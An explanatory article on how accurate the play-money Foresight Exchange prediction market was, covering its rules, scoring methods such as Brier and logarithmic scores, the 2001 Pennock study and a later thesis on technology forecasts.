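# Forecast accuracy of the Foresight Exchange, a play-money prediction market

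## What was the Foresight Exchange, and how can a market's accuracy be measured?

The Foresight Exchange (FX) was a web game in which players bet play money on open questions about science, technology and society. It opened in September 1994 as Idea Futures. Each question, or claim, had a yes-or-no answer and traded at a price between 0 and 1, which observers read as the probability of a yes. In February 2001, according to the NEC Research Institute press release *The power of play* (2001), FX prices implied a 77% chance that physicists would confirm the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, by 2005. They also implied a 14% chance of a cure for HIV by the same year and a 50% chance of a moon base by 2025. David Pennock, a computer scientist at the institute, and three colleagues tested how accurate such prices were in a study published that month.

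### Origin and rules

The idea came from Robin Hanson, then an artificial intelligence researcher and later an economist. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities and journals reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed a betting market on disputed scientific questions, whose odds would serve as the current expert consensus. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed for decades. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered odds of 1 to 4 on his own theory. His opponents would then have had to bet against him or accept odds that gave him a 20% chance of being right.

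Gambling laws were an obstacle to a real-money version, so the first working market used play money. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, an entry in the archive of an arts prize that the game won in 1995, traces it to a University of Calgary discussion group that came across one of Hanson's articles in 1994. Two members, Sean Morgan and Mark James, wrote most of the software. That September they announced a test version on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. The first players were already excited about nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which may have influenced their bets and therefore the market's forecasts.

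Membership had passed 600 by April 1995. Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* gives a count of over 1,500 players and over 200 questions, but the count is undated. Hanson started the page in June 1996 and revised it later, and Risk's *Idea futures invade Net* (1995) had already put the number of traders at 1,500 in November 1995. The figure is therefore safer as a description of the mid to late 1990s than as a headcount for 2000, around the time of the 2001 study.

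Players wrote the claims themselves. Anyone could post one for a $50 fee, which was meant to keep people from swamping the organisers with questions, the game's spokesman told the Los Angeles Daily News (1995). The organisers rejected sports claims because people could already bet on sports in Las Vegas. Members debated a claim's wording on mailing lists before it opened, and the rules called for a volunteer judge independent of the claim's owner, according to Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* (2007). The claims covered varied subjects. Bell (2002), in *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, found claims on cold fusion (priced at 0.12), on a female US president before 2014 (0.41) and on whether mathematicians would settle Goldbach's conjecture. FX claims were limited to questions that a few hundred or a few thousand hobbyists cared about and could word precisely enough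 for a judge to settle, so they are not a random sample of questions about the future.

*Foresight Exchange* (O'Connor, 2003), written by a prospective player, describes how trading worked. Someone who thought a claim likely bought YES at the market price, say 0.30, and someone who doubted it bought NO at one minus that price, 0.70. If the event happened, each YES paid 1 FX dollar and each NO paid nothing; if it did not, the payments went the other way. The two stakes added up to exactly 1 FX dollar, which funded the winner's payment. A few claims had more complicated payouts.

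A trade needs a willing buyer and a willing seller. Some later prediction markets use a market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell at some price. In August 2005, *ideafutures Project Page* (Kittlitz, 2005) still listed a simple market maker among the improvements the FX software needed, as a way to increase liquidity. The last price of a rarely traded claim could therefore be an old one, agreed by two people who had since changed their minds.

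### Why a price can stand for a probability

A YES pays 1 if the claim comes true and 0 otherwise, so a trader who believes the claim has probability q expects a YES to pay q on average. If the price p of a YES is below q, the trader expects to gain q − p on each one and should buy, which pushes the price up. If p is above q, the trader should buy NO, which pushes the price down. Trading stops when nobody who still has funds sees a large enough gain to keep trading. The price is then a kind of compromise among the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each of them staked.

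New evidence also changes the price through trading. Bell gives the invented example of a claim that heat waves are linked to earthquakes. The claim's owner opens it at 0.25, sceptical geophysicists bet the price down to 0.04, and speculators who have read the owner's paper bring it back up to 0.12. Another researcher then publishes a supporting correlation, some sceptics sell out at a small loss, and the price rises to 0.19.

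Real markets give this reading some support. *The Power of Play* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2000) points out that studies of horse racing have found that the odds very closely match how often horses actually win.

Even so, a claim's price can differ from its probability for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Two heavily traded FX claims asserted only that the dates 1 January 2007 and 1 January 2015 would exist. Both were almost certain to pay 1, yet in July 2003 O'Connor saw them trading at 0.95 and 0.93. He attributed this to players' limited funds. A player who put FX dollars into the 2007 claim would earn about 5% over nearly three and a half years, and anyone with a better use for the funds would leave the mispricing alone. Page and Clemen (2013) later modelled a related effect: when traders dislike waiting and earn no interest on the funds they have tied up, those whose beliefs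 are close to the market price stay out, and long-dated prices become less well calibrated. An error of five points on a near-certain claim is modest, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between long-range prices.

Play money gave a deeper reason to doubt the market's accuracy. In the economic theory of how markets pool information, traders maximise expected utility, which they get from money or what it buys. FX dollars bought nothing, and Pennock and colleagues thought the remaining rewards were entertainment, education and bragging rights. Economists often distrust laboratory experiments with unpaid subjects for the same reason.

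Using play money could make prices less accurate. A player might bet on the moon base just because they like the idea, since losing has no serious consequences outside the game. Another player who notices the error might not bother to correct it. Hanson's original proposal includes a story about a laboratory that spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, bets on the result before announcing it, and comes away with $400,000. No FX player could pay for an experiment that way, so a play-money market can at best collect what its players already know or can cheaply find out.

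Hanson thought the odds in play-money games were "often too optimistic", though good under the circumstances, and he expected a real-money market to do much better. Bell thought no play-money market could fully reproduce the incentives of a real-money one.

Pennock's guess, reported in Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts Closing Up Nine Points*, was that play-money markets nonetheless forecast well because many informed players want to show off, which they do by betting accurately. Play money can also filter traders as real money does. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes how, in prediction markets generally, traders who know more acquire more assets and so gain more influence over prices. This can happen with FX dollars as long as players want them. Theory gives a reason to expect weaker incentives with play money,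 but finding out how much accuracy suffers requires comparing prices with outcomes.

### Scoring the prices

The Higgs claim failed because physicists did not announce the particle until 2012. But 0.77 could still have been a good price, because events with a probability of 77% fail to happen 23 times in 100 on average. Judging a market's accuracy requires many claims and a rule for comparing prices with results.

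In a set of N settled claims, claim i had price pᵢ, and its outcome xᵢ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Claims with the same (or nearly the same) price form a group. Group k has nₖ claims at price pₖ, of which a share fₖ came true. The base rate, b, is the share of all N claims that came true.

**Calibration** is agreement between prices and frequencies: fₖ should be close to pₖ in every group, so that about 20% of the claims priced at 0.2 come true. The average squared gap measures how far a market falls short:

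calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²

**Discrimination** is how well the prices separate claims that come true from claims that do not. One measure is how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate:

discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ (fₖ − b)²

Here higher is better, and zero means that claims at every price came true equally often.

The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between price and outcome, and lower is better:

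Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

The **logarithmic score** is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better:

logarithmic score = (1/N) Σ [xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

On average, both scores are best when the price equals the true probability. For a claim with true probability q, the expected Brier score of a price p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. The expected logarithmic score is highest at the same price.

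Suppose five claims all trade at 0.2 and one comes true. The prices are perfectly calibrated. The logarithmic score is (ln 0.2 + 4 ln 0.8)/5, or about −0.50, and the Brier score is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04)/5 = 0.16. If all five had traded at 0.5, the price for someone with no information, both scores would have been worse, at about −0.69 and 0.25.

Yet the market at 0.2 is useless to anyone who wants to know *which* claim will come true. It prices every claim at the base rate, and a person who knew only that one claim in five tends to succeed could have done the same without reading any of them. Good calibration is therefore a weaker compliment than it sounds. The Brier score makes the point exactly, because with claims grouped by identical price it splits into parts:

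Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

The last term depends only on the claims, and in the example it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The market at 0.2 has no calibration error and no discrimination, so its score is 0.16. The constant price of 0.5 has a calibration error of 0.3² = 0.09, so its score is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

To beat 0.16, a market has to price likely claims higher than unlikely ones. Suppose 20 of 100 claims come true. A better market prices 20 claims at 0.8, of which 16 come true, and the other 80 at 0.05, of which 4 come true. It is as well calibrated as a market that prices every claim at 0.2, and far more useful.

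| Prices on 100 claims, 20 of which come true | Calibration error | Discrimination | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| All at 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.16 |
| 20 at 0.8, 80 at 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.26 | 0.07 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a claim priced at 0.01 comes true, its squared error is 0.98, about four times the error at a price of 0.5. Its logarithm is −4.61, nearly seven times as bad as the −0.69 at a price of 0.5, and at a price of 0 the penalty is infinite. A few upsets among claims priced near 0 can therefore sharply lower a market's logarithmic score while barely changing its Brier score.

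Scores from different sets of claims are also hard to compare. If only 5% of claims come true, a constant price of 0.05 earns a Brier score of about 0.05, which is better than the good market's score in the table, even though the price is the same for every claim. A fair comparison scores rival forecasts on the same claims, or at least compares each market's score with the score from always forecasting that market's base rate.

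Luck also complicates the measurement. If five independent claims each have a true probability of 0.2, exactly one comes true only 41% of the time, and none does 33% of the time. With 100 such claims, the share that comes true has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is tolerable. But FX claims were not always independent. O'Connor noticed that claims on George W. Bush and Howard Dean in the 2004 presidential election ought to move together, and linked claims provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

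A market's measured accuracy depends on when its prices are recorded, as well as on the formula used to score them. *Modelling Information Incorporation in Markets, with Application to Detecting and Explaining Events* (2013) proves that, under certain assumptions about efficiency, prices in a betting market converge in expectation toward the eventual outcome. A price recorded the day before a claim settles should therefore look much more accurate than one recorded two years earlier, even if the traders were equally skilful on both dates. The time between recording and settlement is called the horizon, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it.

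## What did Pennock and colleagues find in 2001?

Pennock and colleagues tested Foresight Exchange prices against the outcomes of 161 settled claims. They recorded each claim's price thirty days before it expired, sorted the claims into six groups by price, and counted how many in each group had come true. The share that came true in each group was close to the group's prices. For example, roughly one in five of the claims priced at around 0.2 came true. However, the sample was small, and the test only used prices from thirty days before expiry.

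### One test, three publications

The long version, *The Power of Play* (NEC technical report 2000-168), covers both price coherence and forecast accuracy in market games. Prices are coherent if equivalent bundles of securities trade at about the same price. Pennock and colleagues measured coherence only on HSX, the film market, but measured forecast accuracy on both HSX and FX. Their evidence that players find and remove riskless profits therefore comes from HSX, and for FX they only compared prices with outcomes.

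A two-page letter in Science, *The real power of artificial markets* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2001), followed on 9 February 2001. It featured FX prominently and addressed science policymakers, who often have to judge the probability of future events. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, quotes the key passage in a notice on its website, *Idea futures in Science*. The four researchers considered whether prices produced only by competition in a play-money game can be trusted. They answered, "To an extent, yes," because FX prices "strongly correlate with observed outcome frequencies".

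That August the team presented *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games* (Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues, 2001) at KDD, a data mining conference. They added a Formula One prediction contest and treated all three games as sources of data from which an outsider could extract forecasts. They called FX prices "reliable indicators of future developments in science and technology", whereas in the technical report they had written more generally of uncertain future events. They reported no new FX experiment with this change of wording. All three publications use the same set of settled claims, so their agreement is not replication.

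### From 161 claims to six points

*Technological Forecasting by Artificial Asset Markets*, a doctoral thesis at the Vienna University of Technology (Sampathkumar, 2006), reproduces the FX diagram and gives the cut-off date for the test's sample as 8 September 2000. FX had then been open for almost exactly six years.

Pennock and colleagues first kept only claims with a definite yes or no answer. This removed the "scaled" claims, which paid out on a sliding scale. In Sampathkumar's example, a YES pays 1 FX dollar if an event happens before a certain date and ten cents less for each month of delay after that, so the price reflects an expected date, not a probability. Even an ordinary claim could end without a definite answer. One claim was that X.400, an e-mail standard, would be irrelevant by 2000. Its rules listed conditions for a yes and conditions for a no, and if some of each were met,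 the two sides would split the money equally.

The researchers then took the price of each remaining claim thirty days before it expired and divided the claims into six groups by that price. For each group, they plotted the share of claims that came true against the average price. If a market is perfectly calibrated, every point on this plot, called a reliability diagram, falls on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

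Sampathkumar described all six FX points as very close to the diagonal, but noticed that claims in the highest-priced group came true somewhat less often than their prices implied. He thought this looked like a systematic bias.

### How much the error bars allow

The researchers drew a 95% error bar around each point to allow for luck. One standard way to calculate such a bar treats the group's underlying success rate, θ, as unknown and starts from a uniform prior, which means that every value of θ between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely before anyone looks at the results. If k of n independent claims come true, the probability of that result is proportional to

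θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Multiplying this by a uniform prior leaves its shape unchanged. Rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). The bar runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

To illustrate with invented group counts, suppose the 161 claims had fallen evenly into the six groups, about 27 in each, and 5 of the 27 claims priced near 0.2 had come true. The distribution would then be Beta(6, 23), with a mean of 0.21 and a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.37.

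This interval rules out some serious failures. Five successes in 27 would be very surprising if claims priced at 0.2 came true 50%, 40% or 5% of the time. But the result is consistent with a true rate of 12% or 30%. If the true rate was 30%, a player who knew this could have bought every claim at 0.2 and expected a 50% profit on the stake. The test could not show whether that opportunity existed.

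The width also depends on where the group lies and how many claims are in it:

| Illustrative group | Share that came true | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 27 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| 5 of 27 | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| 14 of 27 | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.69 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.52 |

The last row matters because real groups are rarely equal in size. A month before expiry, many claims have prices near 0 or 1, which could leave few in the middle. With only ten claims in a group, the interval around 0.2 is wide enough to include 0.5. Estimating a success rate near 0.2 to within five percentage points would require about 250 claims in that group, or roughly 1,500 across six groups of that size.

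The six groups together are more informative than any one of them. Across all 161 claims, the average gap between price and outcome has a standard error of at most 4 percentage points, so if every FX price had been too high by the same 8 points or more, the error would probably have been visible. However, a sample this small can easily miss a mixture of errors, with some prices too high and others too low.

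The top group is also too small to show that the shortfall Sampathkumar saw there reflects overpricing. Suppose the average price was 0.9 and 22 of 27 claims came true, a share of 0.81. The 95% interval would be 0.63 to 0.92, which includes 0.9. Sampathkumar also cites a 1999 piece by Kittlitz on the opposite pattern, the "longshot bias", in which bettors overprice unlikely outcomes and underprice likely ones. The sample is too small to show which of the two patterns FX had, if either.

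### Late prices

Thirty days is short for an FX claim. Sampathkumar puts the typical horizon at two to twenty years, so the final thirty days make up 4% of a two-year claim's life and less than 0.5% of a twenty-year claim's.

By then the answer is often nearly settled. The thesis includes trade histories for several technology claims, three of which ran until 1 January 2000. A snapshot of last-traded prices on 2 December 1999 would have recorded 0.99 for the claim about X.400, which came true, and 0.02 for the claim that someone would demonstrate a universal computer built from DNA, which failed. The DNA claim had traded at 0.23 almost exactly two years earlier. Its squared error was about 0.05 at that price and 0.0004 at the later one.

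The third claim was about Osprey 2, a planned generator powered by ocean waves. It paid out if the machine was destroyed within a year of installation or had not been installed by 1 January 2000. A month before that date, players hardly needed to forecast anything, because it was enough to know whether the generator was in the water. The last price was 0.96, and the claim came true.

Late prices therefore make FX look better on discrimination and on both scores. They affect calibration less directly, since a good market should be calibrated at any horizon, but they largely avoid the distortion from long waits that Page and Clemen modelled. The five-point error on the claim that 1 January 2007 would exist, spread evenly over three and a half years, is about a tenth of a point per month, so a thirty-day test would barely detect it.

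The price thirty days before settlement is a better choice than the final price, because the last trade may have been made after the news came out. With a month to go, traders usually still had something to predict, though sometimes not much.

Late in a claim's life, the last recorded price can be old. The Osprey claim did not trade between 23 February and 14 December 1999, so its price on 2 December was more than nine months old, though it happened to be a good one. On 3 September 1999 one player sold 63 YES coupons in the X.400 claim in just over three minutes, accepting whatever bids were there, and the price fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Four minutes later someone bought a single coupon at 0.97, and nobody traded the claim again until 16 November. Without that purchase, the last price would have stayed at 0.01 for ten weeks on a claim that came true. In a group of 27 claims, one such misleading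 price moves the observed frequency by almost four points. Such prices add noise to the test and probably make FX look less accurate on average than its traders' opinions were.

### Which claims were in the sample

Pennock and colleagues had to leave out claims that were still open, because those can't be scored. As a result, no claim in the sample had run for more than six years. If distant questions are harder, as seems likely, the settled claims make the exchange as a whole look more accurate than it was. Leaving out claims without a definite answer probably makes discrimination look better too, because traders who expect a dispute over the wording have reason to keep the price away from 0 and 1. It could make calibration look either better or worse.

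Another selection problem biases the results against the market. Many FX claims had the form "X will happen by date D". Such a claim can come true on any day before D but can only fail on D itself, so it is risky to measure accuracy by counting back thirty days from the day a claim closed.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, and a claim pays if it happens within 36 months. The correct price is 0.52 at the start, 0.30 with 18 months left, and 0.02 with one month left. If we record the price of many such claims one month before each closes, the claims that fail will all be recorded at 0.02, because they close at the deadline. A claim recorded at 0.30 must have closed early, which happens only if the event occurs. Every such claim therefore comes true, and a perfectly calibrated market seems to have underpriced them by 70 points.

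The cut-off in September 2000 makes this worse, because a claim with a deadline in 2005 would normally enter the sample only if the event had happened by then.

How much this affected the FX result depends on what "expiration" meant for claims that settled early. Sampathkumar says the prices were taken thirty days before market closure, which suggests that expiration meant the actual end of trading. If so, the frequencies should have been higher than the prices in at least some groups. Counting back from the scheduled deadline would have caused the opposite problem, because some claims would already have been settled when the prices were taken, and a price near 1 would then reflect a known outcome. Claims about events with a fixed date, such as elections, have neither problem.

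The six points could lie close to the diagonal because FX did well despite a handicap, or because two errors cancelled. For instance, players may have been too optimistic, as Hanson suspected, while the sampling favoured claims that came true. The six points alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Related claims, and what a diagonal leaves out

The Beta calculation assumes that claims are independent, but FX claims were sometimes related. Correlation between claims makes the error bars too short, though it does not bias the result in a particular direction. If the 27 claims in a group came in nine sets of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within each set, they would carry about as much information as 13 or 14 independent claims, and the error bar should be about 40% longer.

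The 161 FX claims were on many topics, which makes them much stronger evidence than a sample drawn from a single election would have been. In the technical report, Pennock and colleagues described the claims as covering a variety of uncertain events, and Sampathkumar thought it notable that one exchange could handle both physics and politics.

The diagram shows some discrimination as well as calibration. FX's six points are at different prices, and claims with higher prices came true more often. A market that priced every claim at the base rate would have produced a single point.

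The amount of discrimination depends on how many claims each point represents. If six points lay exactly on the diagonal, at 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and each represented the same number of claims, discrimination as defined earlier would be 0.10. If 80% of the claims were at 0.2 and the rest were split equally among the other five points, it would be 0.04. The points would be in the same places in both diagrams, and only the lengths of the error bars would hint at the difference.

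Points near the diagonal of a reliability diagram also don't show that FX forecast better than anyone else. In the KDD paper's abstract, Pennock and colleagues reported that forecasts from games were "in some cases" more reliable than expert opinions. The comparison with experts that Sampathkumar reproduces concerns the Oscars. For FX he shows only the reliability diagram, with no forecasts of the same claims by physicists or policy analysts. The diagram shows that prices a month ahead roughly matched how often claims came true, but not that they contained information a well-informed person lacked.

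### From "to an extent" to "prescient"

The letter's central finding is that prices "strongly correlate" with outcome frequencies, which does not by itself show that the prices were calibrated. If claims priced at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 came true 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, the correlation would be perfect, but every price would be twice the actual frequency. The evidence for calibration is that the points lie close to the diagonal, where price equals frequency.

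The press release was less cautious than the technical report. In the report, Pennock and colleagues asked whether rewards other than money could produce accurate forecasts, and answered that "in some cases, they can and they do". The press release dropped both that qualification and "to an extent". It stated that past FX prices "did accurately forecast true outcome frequencies", and gave the one-in-five example as support. It also quoted Pennock as saying, a little more cautiously, that people could look to HSX and FX "with some confidence" for evidence of future trends.

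In July, Discover called FX shares "similarly prescient" to those on HSX and reported that claims priced at 20 or 80 cents came true about 20% or 80% of the time. This fairly describes where the points lay, but the article omitted the error bars and the thirty-day horizon, so a reader would naturally take it to apply to any FX price on any day.

The Foresight Institute called the letter "a strongly positive review" in a headline and quoted "To an extent, yes" in full below it. A later Institute notice, *A Study on Artificial Markets (Idea Futures)*, attributed to one of the researchers the view that players can be as accurate as stock-market investors. The FX test could not have supported this view because it included no investors. In the press release, Pennock had said only that game markets behave "in some ways like real markets".

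Probably the most misleading step was that the press release placed the FX result directly after the current prices for the Higgs boson, an HIV cure and a moon base. Those claims had between four and 24 years left to run, while the test had examined prices with 30 days left.

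## How well did the Foresight Exchange forecast technology years ahead?

The 2001 test used only prices from a month before expiry, but Sampathkumar looked at the whole trading history of ten technology claims. He concluded that, on average, FX prices favoured the eventual outcome with a probability above 75% for about the last two years of trading. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because he calculated it knowing the outcomes, and a market that priced every claim at a constant 0.2 would have beaten FX on the same measure. His data suggest that prices were good in the last year or so of trading, and give little reason to trust earlier prices.

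### Ten claims

Sampathkumar searched for claims on FX and on Innovation Futures, a market linked to the magazine MIT Technology Review. A claim qualified if it forecast a technology, had finished by the start of 2004, had run for more than a year, and had attracted more than five traders and more than 30 trades. Ten claims from FX qualified, and none from Innovation Futures did.

In the table, lead time is how long before the last trade the price settled on the right side, as explained below.

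| Claim | Years traded | Outcome | Highest probability on the wrong answer | Lead time, raw prices (years) | Lead time after smoothing (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiga computer dead by 1997 | 1.4 | No | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IBM's OS/2 killed before 1997 | 1.7 | No | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MiniDiscs outsell CDs in 1997 | 2.2 | No | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| X.400 irrelevant by 2000 | 4.3 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
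| Osprey 2 wave generator fails | 4.2 | Yes | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DNA-based universal computer | 4.7 | No | 0.55 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Communication through time | 5.3 | No | 0.60 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Unix irrelevant by 2000 | 5.8 | No | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Pulse" radio becomes popular | 2.2 | No | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gravitational waves detected by 2003 | 8.3 | No | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | | | 1.48 | 1.95 |

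Eight of the ten claims failed. Someone who assumed that no new technology would arrive by its deadline, and that no established one would disappear, would have got nine right and missed only X.400. The set is therefore a poor test of whether a market can spot the rare technology that succeeds.

Seven of the ten claims had stopped trading before the September 2000 cut-off for the 2001 test. They were probably among its 161 claims, so the ten are also not a fresh sample.

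### What "two years in advance" measures

Sampathkumar first flipped the prices where necessary, so that 0 always stood for what eventually happened and 1 for the opposite. He then divided each claim's history into intervals, noted the worst price in each, and looked for the point after which the price stayed at or below 0.25. The time from that point to the last trade is the lead time. (He called it the forecast horizon.)

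Nobody could have calculated this while the claim was open. A trader who sees a price of 0.15 doesn't know whether it will stay low or whether the claim will turn out to be false. Between two and a half and three years before trading ended, the claim that Unix would be irrelevant by 2000 traded as high as 0.85. Anyone who applied the 75% rule then would have wrongly concluded that the claim would come true.

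Six of the ten claims traded at some point at a price that gave the wrong answer a probability of 90% or more. Some of these trades were very small; the pulse radio claim, for example, opened with a single coupon at 0.90. But the Unix claim's price stayed high for more than a few trades, since even its average over 25 trades reached 0.73 more than two years before the claim ended.

A market can also score well on this measure by pricing every claim low, if most claims fail. If FX had priced all ten claims at 0.2 throughout trading, the eight that failed would have had lead times equal to their whole trading lives, and the two that succeeded would have had none. The average lead time would have been 80% of a claim's duration, or 3.2 years, compared with FX's actual 59%, or 1.95 years.

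Even with a better-balanced set of claims, traders could achieve long lead times without much insight. In the example of the 36-month claim on an event with a 2% chance each month, the correct price falls below 0.25 with 14 months left if the event hasn't happened. A trader who tracked only the time remaining would therefore get a lead time of 39% of the claim's duration on every such claim that failed.

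The published averages also depend on how Sampathkumar treated sudden price swings. On raw prices, the average lead time was 1.48 years, or 49% of duration. He then smoothed each price history in two ways, with a 25-trade moving average and with a fifth-order polynomial, a flexible curve fitted to the whole history. For each claim he used the shorter of the two smoothed lead times, or the raw one if that was longer. The resulting lead time can never be shorter than the raw one, and this method produced the averages of two years and 59% in his abstract.

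There was a case for some smoothing, because a few trades could move the price sharply without reflecting a change in the market's forecast. On 23 August 1997, one player bought six YES coupons in the MiniDisc claim at 0.96 and 0.98, and two days later the price was back at 0.03. But the polynomial uses prices from after the forecast date, which no forecaster has, and at some points it gave prices below zero. The raw figures also depart from the strict rule in at least one case. Under that rule, the MiniDisc claim had a lead time of less than three weeks, but the table lists it with a full year. Correcting that entry alone lowers the raw average to about 1.4 years.

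Three claims, on X.400, the DNA computer and communication through time, account for 11 of the 19.5 years used to calculate the smoothed average. Few people would give FX much credit for giving a low probability, five years ahead, to communication through time. The median is 1.5 years.

The gravitational-wave claim shows a further problem with counting back from the last trade. Its price fell to 0.25 for good in July 2002, and trading continued until November 2003, which gives the lead time of at least a year. However, the claim required a detection before 1 January 2003, although physicists could have announced it later that year from earlier data. Counting back from that deadline instead, the lead time was less than six months, on a claim that had been open for over seven years.

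### Scores at different distances

A logarithmic score is a better guide because it penalizes confident wrong prices whenever they occur. Sampathkumar used base-10 logarithms, but the scores below are converted to the natural logarithms used earlier, so a constant price of 0.5 scores −0.69.

| Time before the last trade | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 months | −0.08 |
| 1 to 1.5 years | −0.30 |
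| 1.5 to 2 years | −0.37 |
| 2 to 2.5 years | −0.73 |
| 2.5 to 3 years | −0.67 |
| 3 to 3.5 years | −0.43 |
| 4 to 5 years | −0.34 |

Prices were very accurate in a claim's final year, but between two and three years out they were about as informative as a coin toss. They look better again at longer range, probably because of which claims happened to be open. The averages appear to count every trade equally, and the Unix claim had 1,143 of the roughly 3,000 trades, so the poor result at two to three years largely reflects the market's error on that claim.

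A constant price of 0.2 would have scored about −0.34 across all the trades. FX clearly beat that only in the last year and a half. The comparison slightly favors the constant price, because nobody knew in 1995 that exactly two of the ten claims would come true. But someone who suspected that dramatic technology claims tend to miss their deadlines would have chosen a similar number.

Sampathkumar arbitrarily set the pass mark at a log score of −0.1 in base 10, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.79 on the right answer. FX passed at one year. He reported that smoothed prices passed at two years, but the smoothed scores he printed pass only at a year and a half.

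He also looked for a link between lead time and claim length, and saw none worth pursuing. In his chart of *relative* lead time, though, claim length accounts for nearly half of the variation, with longer claims settling on the right answer proportionally later. Without the gravitational-wave claim, that share drops to under a fifth, so ten claims are too few to show whether FX did worse on longer questions.

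### Against other forecasters

To find out whether FX beat other methods, Sampathkumar searched scientific databases and the web for other forecasts of the same ten events. He also asked four research firms, including Gartner and Forrester, for forecasts, but all declined. He found 13 forecasts, covering seven of the events.

The competing forecasts were mostly remarks that Sampathkumar converted into probabilities himself. In August 1995, a writer in Computerworld thought IBM had good reason not to discontinue OS/2. Sampathkumar interpreted this as a 75% chance of survival, when FX implied 64% to 67%. In September 1996, a consultant thought IBM was unlikely to drop the product, which Sampathkumar interpreted as an 85% chance of survival, against 98% on FX. IBM's own representatives, who had an interest in the product, sounded certain both times. Sampathkumar concluded that the direct comparison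 was insufficient because he had supplied the numbers himself.

He then compared the FX scores with those of 20 US election markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. FX scored better in nine of ten stages of a market's life. Since Iowa prices had been more accurate than polls and expert panels, he inferred that FX was better than other ways of forecasting technology.

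No one has shown that FX forecast technology better than specialists did. Comparing its scores with those of the Iowa market doesn't show this, because the two exchanges answered different questions. A New York Senate market had five contracts, and a trader who knew nothing and priced each at 0.2 would get a logarithmic score of −1.61 on the winner. A trader who knew nothing about a yes-or-no FX claim and priced it at 0.5 would score −0.69, so FX could score higher with no more skill. Even if Iowa traders did beat pollsters at elections, that wouldn't show that FX players beat engineers at judging wave generators.

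### The Higgs boson, an HIV cure and a moon base

The three claims in the 2001 press release from Pennock and colleagues, priced at 0.77, 0.14 and 0.50, were much further from their deadlines. None came true in time. Physicists didn't announce the discovery of the Higgs boson until 2012, the first patient known to be cured of HIV had his transplant in 2007, and there was still no moon base at the end of 2025.

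If the three prices were calibrated and the claims independent, the chance that all three would fail was

0.23 × 0.86 × 0.50 ≈ 0.10

A good market would have this much bad luck about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of error.

The three failures are still some evidence that FX was too optimistic. If the true chance of each event was half its price, all three would fail 43% of the time. That is about four times as likely as if the prices were perfectly calibrated, mostly because of the Higgs claim. Hanson suspected on other grounds that play-money odds were too optimistic, and this result should slightly strengthen that suspicion. But three claims picked for a press release are hardly a representative sample. They also may not have been independent, since anything that made players too hopeful about technology in general would have raised all three prices together.

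### Why a distant price can stay wrong

The shortage of funds behind O'Connor's two mispriced date claims can distort any distant price. Say a player believes a claim has probability q, the price is p, there are T years to go, and the player wants a return of r a year. Buying YES is worthwhile only if

q / p > (1 + r)ᵀ

and buying NO only if

(1 − q) / (1 − p) > (1 + r)ᵀ

If neither holds, the player leaves the price alone. For the three claims above, the range of beliefs that would lead a player to do nothing is as follows:

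| Claim | Price | Years left | Player wants 1.5% a year | Player wants 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | 0.77 | 4 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| HIV cure | 0.14 | 4 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Moon base | 0.50 | 24 | 0.29 to 0.71 | any belief |

Even a player certain that there would be no moon base could only double the stake over 24 years, a return of less than 3% a year. The price of 0.50 is therefore very weak evidence of what well-informed players thought. Low returns are a weaker explanation for the Higgs price, since anyone who put the chance at 60% had a good reason to buy NO at either rate of return.

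This is a simplified version of the effect that Page and Clemen modelled. If a claim with a true probability of 0.02 trades at 0.10, buying NO at 0.90 gains about 9% on average, or less than 1% a year if settlement is a decade off. If a claim with a true probability of 0.10 trades at 0.02, a buyer of YES can expect to get back five times the stake. Players therefore correct prices that are too extreme and leave alone prices that are too close to the middle, so distant longshots should be overpriced and distant favourites underpriced.

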